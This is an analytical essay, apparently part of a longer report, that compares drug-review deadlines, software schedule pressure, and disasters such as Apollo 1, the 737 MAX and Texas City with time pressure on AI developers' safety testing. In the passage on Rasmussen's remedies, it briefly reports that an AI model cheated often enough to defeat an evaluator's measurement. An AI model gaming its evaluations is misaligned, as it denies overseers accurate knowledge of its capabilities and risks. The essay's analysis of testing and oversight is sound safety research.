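*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before their review deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. The study looked for serious problems that emerged later, mainly safety withdrawals and new black-box warnings, the strongest the FDA can require on a label. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning (1.2 to 20.5). Both estimates were very uncertain.

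Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the original data, 14% of near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others had one of these two problems. The odds were therefore 14 to 86 and 3 to 97, a ratio of about 5.3 before statistical adjustment.

The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency had missed many too. After the corrections, KFF Health News reported, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The unadjusted odds ratio fell to about 3.4. These percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, so misclassifying a few drugs can change the result substantially.

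The same agency reviewed both groups of drugs while receiving the same fees, so a shortage of money can't easily explain the difference between them. The FDA still had a financial reason to meet its deadlines, since it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed them. Reviewers hurried partly to protect a budget that was ample at the time, much as an AI developer might hurry to protect its sales.

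However, differences between the drugs themselves might explain the result. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and take until the deadline over difficult ones, which could be riskier however long anyone studied them. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal. They suspected that rushing did the most damage in the last stage of a review, when staff settle the label and the risk management plan.

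Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also disputed the first study, so both sides had a stake in the argument.

Later studies also had conflicting results. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described one that covered more than 200 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. Closeness to the deadline did not predict either outcome. Patient Care Online summarized another, which covered 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found more safety problems among those approved near the deadline. That study also counted milder safety notices, which gave it 123 events and a better chance of detecting a difference,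 but only three of those events were withdrawals.

All these studies test whether reviewers do worse near a deadline. Researchers can also test whether drugs became less safe once the FDA had both the deadlines and the money. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Nardinelli was one of these researchers too, and much else about medicine changed over the period. But the finding is consistent with extra staff making up for some of the harm from hurrying.

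### Informal deadlines

Regulators also seem to hurry when they face no penalty for being late. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, counted drug approvals by calendar month. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, whereas an even spread would put about 8% in each month. The researchers knew of no formal calendar-year quota at any of these agencies, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. They think reviewers simply want to finish pending work before the year ends.

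Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs. The evidence was firmer for the EU than for the United States, where the result was only marginally significant in comparisons of drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and controlling for how widely Americans used each drug didn't change the finding. Companies didn't seem to be timing risky applications for a lenient review, since drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more adverse effects than the rest.

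Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated the harm. About 77 drugs a year won approval in December in the US and EU, and a typical drug approved in another month had about 1,200 reports of adverse effects. If each December drug had 20% more, that would add about 18,500 reports a year. If 7.6% of those involved a death, as in the American data, rushed reviews would have led to about 1,400 deaths a year. This assumes that hurry caused the whole difference and that the drugs caused the deaths. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the overall effect was harmful.

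The more approvals an agency left until December, the more adverse effects there were per drug approved that month. A larger budget might help if it paid for enough reviewers to prevent the backlog, but it would help less if reviewers hurried simply because the year was ending.

### Budget and schedule pressure in software

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, measured budget pressure and schedule pressure separately, which few other researchers have done. Their data came from projects at an international technology firm with $25 billion in annual revenue. They expected each kind of pressure to have a U-shaped effect on project time and effort, with the best results at a moderate level. Budget pressure had this effect, as projects with very loose or very tight budgets took longer and needed more work than those in between.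 Schedule pressure had no significant U-shaped effect, perhaps because clients' involvement in the projects cancelled out the benefits of moderate schedule pressure.

Budget pressure had the clearer effect, which counts somewhat against the assumption that a rich company's main problem must be time. But the researchers adjusted for software quality rather than treating it as an outcome, so they did not show whether either kind of pressure produced more faults. The lack of a curved relationship also doesn't rule out a steady effect in one direction.

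An earlier version did look at quality. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, used data from 1984 to 1994 from an information technology firm with revenue of $1 billion a year. They defined pressure as the share of the team's estimated time that management cut:

time pressure = (team's estimate − management's schedule) / team's estimate

If a team asks for ten months and gets eight, the pressure is 0.2. In these data, schedule pressure had a U-shaped effect, and projects finished soonest at a pressure of 0.55, which would mean giving that team four and a half months. An optimum this extreme suggests that either the teams' estimates were very generous or the small sample produced an unreliable curve.

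Nan and colleagues found no significant effect of schedule pressure on quality, but they acknowledged that small samples can miss real effects. Their quality measure was also a poor guide to safety. They divided lines of code by the number of faults staff found in the final tests, so a team that rushed those tests could find fewer faults and score higher.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. In most of the high-quality studies, developers under time pressure got more done but produced lower-quality work. According to interviews in several studies, the work people skip includes code reviews, tests of individual components and documentation. Experience may help, since professionals in an accounting study improved under time pressure while students got worse.

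Time pressure appeared most often during quality assurance. Testing comes late in a project, so delays in earlier stages probably reduce the time left for it. One of the studies found that companies with rapid releases test closer to the deadline.

Few of these studies separate a lack of time from a lack of money. In one survey, developers most often blamed a lack of "time or budget" for failing to record the reasons behind their designs, an answer that combines the two causes. The review also suggests that time pressure usually comes from poor estimates of how much work a project needs. Better planning could reduce that pressure even if rivals did not change their behaviour.

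Kuutila and colleagues also describe an internet start-up that researchers observed for 19 months. Its market moved quickly, but its managers also deliberately created a sense of emergency so that people would decide faster. This helped the company grow at first, but growth seemed to require still faster decisions, and managers began to ignore valid objections. The company reached a value of $125 million and then went bankrupt.

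### Austin's model of slack and shortcuts

Giving people more time does not always improve their work. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Robert Austin, 2001) models developers who care about quality but worry that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. A developer whose task turns out to be hard can either take a shortcut that managers won't notice or do the job properly and finish late. Managers can't tell whether a late developer had a hard task or is slow. The more often other people finish late, the less a missed deadline damages anyone's reputation.

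To use invented numbers, suppose a developer has 4 units of regret after taking a shortcut. After finishing late, its regret is 10 units multiplied by the share of tasks that people can complete properly on time.

| Tasks that people can't complete properly on time | Cost of finishing late | Tasks on which developers take shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | None |
| 40% | 6 | 40% |
| 10% | 9 | 10% |
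| 0% | 10 | None |

With the tightest deadlines, most people are late and nobody minds much, so developers do their work properly. If managers add enough slack that only 40% of tasks are impossible to do properly on time, finishing late becomes embarrassing and developers take shortcuts on all of those tasks. More slack reduces shortcuts, but eliminates them only if it allows enough time for the hardest task. Austin concluded that managers could do better by setting deadlines so tight that people regularly miss them.

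Nan and colleagues point out that the model leaves out stress and motivation. The model also fits individual workers' deadlines better than launch dates, because a late launch can lose customers even if every other developer is late too. Still, an extra week may do little for a safety team if whoever uses it looks slow or obstructive. Managers would have to allow more time and make it acceptable to finish late.

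### The rework loop

Hurrying can also create extra work that takes up the time it was supposed to save. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) models a lending centre at a large British bank, based on the centre's records, interviews and observation. When work piled up, employees spent less time on each customer and made more mistakes. Some of those mistakes came back as extra work, which increased the pressure.

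Suppose a team can handle 100 cases a week. If a fraction r of all the cases it handles must be redone, its total weekly workload is the number of new cases divided by (1 − r).

1. The team works carefully and 5% of cases come back. With 90 new cases a week, it has about 95 to handle and keeps up.
2. New cases rise to 100 for a while. The total would be about 105, so people start to hurry.
3. Hurrying raises the share that comes back to 20%. The total is now 125 cases, and people have to hurry even more.
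4. New cases fall to 90 again. If people are still hurrying, the total is about 113, so they can't catch up on a workload they used to manage.

Paying for overtime or trained temporary staff until the backlog is gone could break this loop. But Oliva and Sterman found that employees also lowered their standards. They got used to spending less time on each customer and did not fully return to the old level when the pressure eased, so a short period of overload could do lasting damage.

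The study can't separate time from money, because the bank could have chosen to pay for more staff. It covers a single bank, and we can only speculate about the closest equivalent at an AI developer. For example, a dangerous fault that testers miss might later need an emergency fix in a model already on sale, which would take people away from testing the next one. Some models of software projects in the review by Kuutila and colleagues contain similar feedback loops. In one, hurrying can make a project finish earlier or later, depending on how many errors it introduces.

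### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board found that the most probable cause was an electrical arc. The cabin was full of pressurized pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. Staff had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

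The board found many signs of hurry. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out, and issued another 623 orders after delivery. NASA released 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the rehearsal and four more pages on the morning of the rehearsal. The board concluded that the revisions came too late for staff to become familiar with the procedure, but did not contribute to the accident.

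NASA had plenty of money by ordinary standards. Its budget had grown more than tenfold since 1960, and its most pressing limit was President Kennedy's goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, ahead of the Soviet Union. Time and budget pressures are harder to separate inside the Apollo programme. In 1965 its director, Samuel Phillips, complained to North American about rising costs as well as late deliveries.

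The schedule was only part of the explanation. NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because it kept the spacecraft light and simple, and had used it on previous flights without a fatal fire. More time would have given engineers more opportunity to question that choice, but their past success gave them little reason to. After the fire, NASA redesigned the spacecraft, waited about 20 months before flying another Apollo crew, and still reached the Moon in July 1969. The schedule could absorb a longer delay than managers had been willing to accept, though they could not have known that in January 1967.

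### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a rival's product can put pressure on both schedules and costs. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering an entirely new aircraft when American Airlines agreed to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus in July 2011. Within weeks, Boeing committed to the quicker and cheaper option of putting new engines on its existing 737.

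Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left the system out of pilots' manuals.

The US House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX crashes, published in September 2020, described "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, which had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing production. The committee found evidence of schedule pressure in a countdown clock that managers had kept in a meeting room. It also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so the company had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

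Boeing could have afforded a more cautious programme. It spent more than $40 billion buying back its shares between 2013 and early 2019. It also had at least a little time to spare, since it delivered the first MAX in May 2017, some months earlier than originally planned. But a few more months would not have removed the commercial reason to avoid simulator training. Time and cost are harder to separate here than at NASA, because Boeing was competing on the delivery date and on what the aircraft would cost airlines to buy and operate.

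Like the earlier examples of cost-cutting, both accidents are weak evidence on their own, because investigators looked for signs of hurry only after a disaster.

### Experiments on scarce time and scarce money

Psychologists can control scarcity more precisely, but only with much smaller stakes. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2012) randomly gave people large or small budgets in simple games. The budget was shots at a target in one game and seconds to answer quiz questions in another. The shots stood in for money because players could spend, save or borrow them.

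Players with few shots aimed more carefully. But when they could borrow shots from later rounds at high interest, they borrowed too much and scored worse than similar players who couldn't borrow. Players who were short of time in a quiz made the same mistake. In another version of the quiz, a preview of the next round's questions helped players with plenty of time but not those with little, apparently because they were concentrating on the current round.

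If shortages of time and money both lead people to neglect the future, older theories about cost-cutting might need little change to apply to organizations that are short of time. A testing team that skips a check to meet a deadline, and has to deal with the consequences during the next release, is borrowing time much as people short of money borrow cash.

Attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. The 2012 paper also claimed that players with small budgets did worse on a later test of attention, but Camerer and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this when they repeated 21 experiments from leading journals. Shah and colleagues (2019) then repeated their own studies with larger samples and reproduced the borrowing result but not the attention result. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from the wider literature on scarcity and got significant results in the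 original direction for only four. The borrowing finding is therefore fairly solid, but it concerns individuals playing short games. An organization can guard against the same mistake by assigning someone without a deadline to plan ahead.

### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The studies make it likely that tight deadlines can weaken checks even in well-funded organizations. Software research provides the broadest evidence that quality falls. Research on drug review comes closest to holding money constant, but its most serious findings are still disputed. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that extra money would not help. Boxed warnings did not become noticeably more common after the FDA received deadlines and fees at the same time, and more trained staff could have relieved some of the pressure at the bank.

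None of these studies gave similar teams different amounts of time and money and then counted the dangerous faults they missed. AI developers could run such a test by planting known faults in several models and dividing testers into four groups, each with a short or long testing period and a small or large budget. If a larger budget helped the hurried testers find as many faults as those with more time, money would be a good substitute for time. If it made no difference, the argument that deadlines limit safety work even at well-funded developers would be much stronger.

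Without such a test, it is unclear whether drug review understates or overstates the problem at AI developers. FDA deadlines shorten only the review of evidence that companies have already collected, typically over five to ten years of human trials. GPT-4o's testers had one week to produce the evidence itself, which suggests that a tight deadline could do more harm at AI developers. But an AI developer can run thousands of automated tests at once, which is impossible in a drug trial, and can change or withdraw a model soon after release, whereas a drug company cannot take back a dose that a patient has already taken.

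## Which theories of accidents apply when time is short and money is not

The evidence on deadlines suggests that hurry can weaken safety checks even where money is ample. Researchers did not build most theories of accidents on organizations that were short of money, so this is a weak reason to revise the theories for AI developers, as some have proposed. The best-known research on organizations that avoid accidents began with three that worked under time pressure, at least one of which had plenty of money.

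### Reliable organizations under time pressure

High-reliability organizations run hazardous technology with very few serious failures. Roberts and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study them in the mid-1980s, as she recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group looked at organizations that could easily have had a disaster but had not, rather than starting from a disaster. They chose flight operations on the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

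Roberts quotes Karl Weick, who soon joined the group, describing organizations that did risky work "under time pressure" but, in the best cases, made almost no errors.

The researchers attributed the good safety records mainly to how people worked. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Staff trained continuously, and on the carriers a second crew member watched the first at work. Crews had twenty different communication devices, so an urgent message could get through even if one failed. A manager with a tight budget might see much of this as duplication.

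La Porte and Thomas found in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (1993) that a lack of money rarely stopped engineers from improving the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Their team spent more than 100 person-days there over six months from autumn 1989. Roughly 150 people worked in units that inspected the plant's work, reviewed its procedures or dealt with regulators. About 130 review groups met each year to find the causes of particular faults.

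Each of the plant's two reactors earned $2.4 million a day, or about $100,000 an hour, so lost time was expensive. The plant therefore had ample money but little time, a combination presented as new in the argument about AI developers. Staff who monitored radiation could still halt refuelling work immediately, and nobody could appeal against their decision.

Regulators made it easier to accept such delays. Two inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had an office at the plant and could hold up a restart for days or weeks. The commission also punished problems more severely when it found them itself than when the plant reported them. It once imposed a large fine for a small error in a drawing that had been in storage for seven years, and made the plant check all its other drawings.

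Some invented numbers show how this changed the incentives. Suppose a check would keep one reactor shut for an extra day, at a cost of $2.4 million. If the regulator discovered that staff had skipped the check, it would shut the reactor for 30 days, costing the plant $72 million. Skipping the check saves money on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in 30. The high value of the plant's time therefore gave managers a reason to do the checks as well as a reason to hurry. METR, which tests AI developers' models by agreement, has no power to impose a similar shutdown on them.

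The time pressure was also different. On a carrier's deck or in a control room, it lasts minutes or hours, after which crews can rest, review what happened and train for the next time. At an AI developer, it can last for weeks and start again with the next model. Refuelling at Diablo Canyon is a closer comparison because it could take up to three months, but the plant did it on a regular schedule with largely familiar machinery.

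That familiarity took a long time to build. Roberts notes that all three organizations needed many years to reach the performance the researchers saw. In the 1930s, air traffic controllers still tracked planes with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights. By the 1980s, the organizations knew their work well enough to avoid learning by trial and error, since a single error could be disastrous. AI developers still learn a good deal from releasing models and correcting them, and each new model may behave differently from the one before.

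None of the three had a rival that could overtake it while it was being careful. If controllers delay a flight, the airline can't turn to a faster air traffic control system. Diablo Canyon's owner lost revenue whenever a reactor was idle, but it didn't lose customers to another utility.

High-reliability research also has a selection problem, which Roberts acknowledges. Most studies begin with organizations already considered reliable, so they can't show whether less reliable ones work differently. The original team also studied only parts of larger organizations, such as a ship's flight operations. Under that approach, an AI company's testing team could count as excellent even if executives set launch dates that left it too little time.

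### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a more general account of how organizations lose their safety margins. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. The first is economic failure, where the work costs more than the organization can afford. The second is the heaviest workload people will accept. The third is the limit of safe performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

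Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) describes this as pressure to get more done so that the company makes more money, and says the safety researcher David Woods calls it "faster/better/cheaper pressure". Workers find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both the demand for efficiency and the easier ways of working move the work towards the limit of safe performance.

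Backup protections make this drift hard to notice. If a plant has several barriers against an accident, workers can neglect one without any visible effect, and they may not know that colleagues have neglected another. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. Truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and operations managers put crews under time pressure. Each group was trying to do its own work efficiently, and none could easily see how its choices combined with the others'.

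Rasmussen's account of accidents requires pressure, but not a shortage of money. He wrote that success in a competitive market involves working at the edge of accepted practice, which a profitable company may do as readily as a struggling one. He also included time in what decision-makers try to save. His emphasis on competition may be too narrow, because he also applied his account to Chernobyl, a Soviet state power station with no commercial competitors.

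A developer with more than $100 billion may be far from Rasmussen's boundary of economic failure, though its spending commitments bring it closer. In his account, that boundary can be replaced by the point at which a developer falls too far behind its rivals. Managers then push work away from the new boundary by demanding speed, and the rest of the account needs no change.

His remedies are harder to apply to AI developers. He expected people to use up any extra safety margin, and he thought safety campaigns worked only as long as somebody kept them going. He preferred making the limit of safe performance visible and letting workers practise near it. High-reliability organizations seem to manage this, since a 1989 World Bank workshop described them as working efficiently but safely close to that limit. Testers of a new AI model often can't tell where the limit is. METR, for example, could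 not get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.

Rasmussen also warned that management and law lag behind fast technological change. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. A developer that released a model every seven weeks would bring out about 45 to 75 models in that time.

### A poor refinery in a rich company

The budget pressure in Rasmussen's account can be severe even in a rich company. BP made a profit of more than $15 billion in 2004. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

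Merritt (2007), in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, told Congress about years of pressure to save money at BP's Texas City refinery. She chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion there. In 1999, soon after BP acquired the refinery, its chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company. The refinery lost nearly three-quarters of its training posts. Two control board operators had overseen the unit that later exploded and the one next to it. BP removed one of them, and in 2001 it gave the other a third unit to watch. In 2004, executives asked refineries to cut another 25% from the next year's budget, although audits had warned that underinvestment was putting Texas City at risk of a major accident.

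Total spending at the refinery rose between 2000 and 2004, but most of the increase went to environmental projects and urgent capital needs, and chronic maintenance problems continued. In 2003, BP's own auditors criticized a "checkbook mentality," meaning that managers spent only the money on hand and did not ask for enough to deal with known risks. Safety also counted for just 10% of managers' pay plans, and it was measured only by the rate of personal injuries, which is a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion.

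BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety at Texas City. A spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The evidence against BP is strongest for the unit's outdated blowdown drum, which released the liquid directly into the air. The Board found that cost had discouraged officials from replacing the drum with a flare system, which would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. It is harder to know whether a second operator would have noticed the overfilled tower in time.

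A company's wealth is therefore a poor guide to whether its safety staff have enough resources. BP could easily have paid for a flare system, but it looked expensive to refinery managers working within their own budget. Jan Leike described a similar shortage inside OpenAI, writing that his team had struggled to get compute. Total safety spending can also mislead, because a developer could spend heavily on monitoring and still leave its testers without the datasets they need to test whether someone could fine-tune a model for dangerous uses.

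After the accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted regulators to make companies assess how mergers, reorganizations, downsizing and budget cuts would affect safety. AI developers could do the same assessment before they shorten a schedule.

### How people use extra capacity

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel described the choices that individual workers make under pressure. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), he argued that people constantly trade efficiency against thoroughness because they can rarely have both. Efficiency means using as little time, money, material or effort as possible, while thoroughness means making sure before acting that the conditions are right and that the action will have no unwanted effects. When output matters most, people check less, and the work usually turns out well anyway.

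People often justify a shortcut by telling themselves that something looks fine, or that somebody else has checked it or will check it later. Testers take this kind of shortcut when they rely on results from an earlier checkpoint because the final model is nearly identical. METR's staff avoided such a shortcut by reading a model's failed attempts by hand, and they found faulty tasks.

Hollnagel counted time as a resource from the start, so his efficiency-thoroughness trade-off principle fits a company that has money but little time. Its main weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a check that someone skipped, but the same shortcut would have looked like good judgement if the work had succeeded. Managers can't use the principle to decide in advance how much checking is enough.

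Woods took the idea for the law of stretched systems from the organizational psychologist Larry Hirschhorn. He argues that people push every system to the limit of what it can do, so when an organization gains capacity, they use it to work faster and more intensely. Woods and his colleagues have often cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces had equipment designed to lighten operators' work but used it to demand more from them. In Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods explains that people need to adapt to keep a system working, but unmanaged adaptations can leave it brittle.

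A rich company might still be short of time, partly because when it pays for faster tests, managers may bring the next release forward. The FDA's extra money for drug reviewers came with deadlines, which later became tighter, and OpenAI used advances in reasoning to release models more often.

However, the law is a generalization from examples, and nobody has measured how much of each improvement people use up. Some of the improvement can be left for safety. The FDA's extra reviewers may have offset some of the harm from hurrying.

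### Perrow and the time to intervene

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in unexpected ways. In a tightly coupled one, each event leads to the next so quickly, and there are so few spare parts or alternative methods, that people have little chance to stop a fault from causing harm. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week.

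At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The instruments gave contradictory readings, and operators took more than two hours to stop the leak. They had time to act but misunderstood what was happening, so more time might not have helped without better information.

Perrow's explanation of accidents doesn't depend on money being scarce. An owner can buy more backup equipment, but Perrow warned that this makes a system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail.

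A launch date doesn't create tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because managers can postpone it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Developers can leave a trained model in storage, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat after operators shut it down.

AI systems in use may be much more tightly coupled. Rasmussen noted that information technology lets the effects of one decision spread quickly and widely, citing computerized trading during the Wall Street turbulence of 1987. An AI agent could similarly take many harmful actions before anyone reads the first alert. Developers can give people more time to intervene by releasing a model to a few users first, requiring approval for risky actions or keeping an earlier version ready. These precautions take time to prepare, so a rushed launch can leave a system more tightly coupled than it needs to be.

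### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people come to accept a danger they have already noticed, a process she called the normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable.

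On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that it was too cold to fly. By then, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe, and managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed their usual procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

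Money played an indirect part. NASA had won political support for the shuttle partly by promising that frequent flights would make it economical, so its budget problem put pressure on the schedule. But people can normalize a danger whenever they have a reason to continue and nothing bad has happened yet. At Texas City, most restarts of the distillation tower between 2000 and 2005 involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and Merritt told Congress that BP had not investigated these restarts as near misses.

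Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI developers. They illustrate four mechanisms with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX:

- **Production pressure:** Safety work starts to look like an obstacle, and people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from prior success:** People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
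- **Structural secrecy:** The division of labour and the chain of command keep warnings from those who could act on them.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** Regulators come to trust the companies they regulate and stop checking for themselves.

Barkett and colleagues believe that all four are present at AI developers. None of them depends on a shortage of money. Competition among companies, and between the United States and China, creates the pressure to hurry. When a model passes its tests and causes no obvious harm, people take this as a sign that the tests were good enough. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases, and developers largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

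The evidence for these claims is uneven. Barkett and colleagues say the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers as it did at NASA. The works they cite for this include a theoretical model of an AI race and a 2014 book on superintelligence, neither of which is based on observing how a developer decides on a release. Safety researchers who resigned have given more direct accounts, but people who leave in protest may not be typical of the staff. Caution also prevailed in at least one decision, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

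### The objection about chosen disasters

Barkett and colleagues studied three organizations that had disasters, but they might have found the same four mechanisms in organizations that never had one. They reply that they chose the cases for their records, because disaster investigators obtain documents that other organizations keep private. They add that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, but not how often the mechanisms end in failure.

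This is a reasonable defence of using disasters to study how normalization works, but it does not justify the paper's stronger claim that AI developers are structurally predisposed to drift towards failure. To support that claim, we would need to know how common the mechanisms are in organizations where nothing goes badly wrong.

Suppose 1% of hazardous organizations have a disaster within ten years, and all of those had normalized some danger beforehand. If half of the other organizations had done so, finding normalization at a company would raise the estimated chance of a disaster there from 1% to only about 2%. If just 5% of the others had, the estimate would rise to about 17%.

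Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from nuclear power to healthcare. They take this as a sign that it occurs in any organization that manages risk under competitive pressure. But if it is that widespread, its presence does little to identify which organizations are heading for a disaster.

They acknowledge that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and propose a way to distinguish learning from normalizing danger. Developers that are learning would revise their safety policies in response to new safety information, while those normalizing danger would revise them after competitive events and make the rules more permissive.

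OpenAI's record partly supports each reading. Its 2025 rule let it adjust its requirements in response to a careless competitor, but in 2026 it began rewriting the framework containing that rule after new evidence about its own model. It would be useful to know whether the new version keeps the rule.

Deviance is also hard to identify without a standard to deviate from. NASA had one, because its design was not supposed to allow any damage to the O-rings, but AI developers have few settled rules about how long testing should take. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a much shorter time than GPT-4, which could mean that a shortcut had become normal or that testers had learned where to look. Barkett and colleagues point out that in a field without mature standards, whatever companies currently do becomes the standard.

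### What carries over to AI developers

The table shows how much each theory depends on scarce money and what would have to change for it to fit a rich company that is short of time.

| Theory | Main setting | Does it need scarce money? | Fit with a rich developer short of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-reliability research | Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant | No, the nuclear plant had ample money | Partly fails, because AI developers lack the familiar technology, strong oversight and freedom from rivals |
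| Rasmussen's boundaries | Industrial plants and shipping | No, but it needs pressure for efficiency | Works if falling behind rivals replaces economic failure |
| Hollnagel's trade-off | Everyday work and accidents | No | Applies unchanged |
| Law of stretched systems | Military and other technical operations | No | Applies unchanged, though nobody has measured the effect |
| Perrow's tight coupling | Nuclear and other hazardous technology | No | Applies to AI systems in use but doesn't explain hurried releases |
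| Vaughan's normalization | NASA's shuttle programme | No, though money influenced the schedule | Applies if developers set a standard for how long checks should take |

The wealth of AI developers is therefore little reason to revise these theories. But higher spending, the usual remedy for cost-cutting, is more likely to fail at these companies. Nuclear plants on the regulator's watch list raised their spending sharply in the 1980s, and the money could pay for maintenance and staff they had lacked. A developer that raises its testing budget but keeps the same release date may gain much less, depending on how much of the work extra people or computers can speed up.

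Theories about tight budgets also apply inside these companies. A safety team with too little compute faces much the same problem as the managers at Texas City, and a larger share of the company's resources could solve it without changing the release date.

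## What slack means when time is the scarce resource

A safety team with enough staff and compute can still run out of days. Time slack is the time an organization can spend on checking or correcting without missing a date or losing a position it cares about. At an AI developer, it depends on four things:

- **Float** is the time by which a job can slip without delaying the project.
- **Spare capacity** is reviewers' working time beyond what the usual flow of test findings requires.
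- **A lead** is the time a rival would need to match the developer's best model.
- **Authority to stop a release** is the power to move the date when a check reveals something serious.

A team without authority may be unable to use the time it has, so authority is included here even though it isn't an amount of time. The table compares all four with money.

| Resource | Can a developer save it? | Can it serve another purpose? | Can someone else destroy it? |
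|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes, almost any | Only partly, for example through theft |
| Float | Only until the release date | Yes, later jobs in the same project | Yes, if an earlier job runs late or a manager brings the date forward |
| Spare capacity | No, an unused hour is gone | Yes, other work the reviewers can do | Yes, by sending the reviewers more work |
| Lead | Only while rivals stay behind | Yes, such as testing, security or sales | Yes, by catching up or stealing the model |
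| Authority | Yes, though frequent use may cost support | Yes, if managers or lawmakers give it to someone else | Yes, if whoever granted it withdraws it |

### Float and schedule reserve

Planners calculate a job's float by subtracting the earliest day it can finish from the latest day it can finish without delaying the project. If the red team can finish on day 9 and the review committee needs its results on day 12, the red team has three days of float. Jobs that follow one another share float, so if the red team uses all three days, the people who write up its results have none. Jobs on the critical path start with no float.

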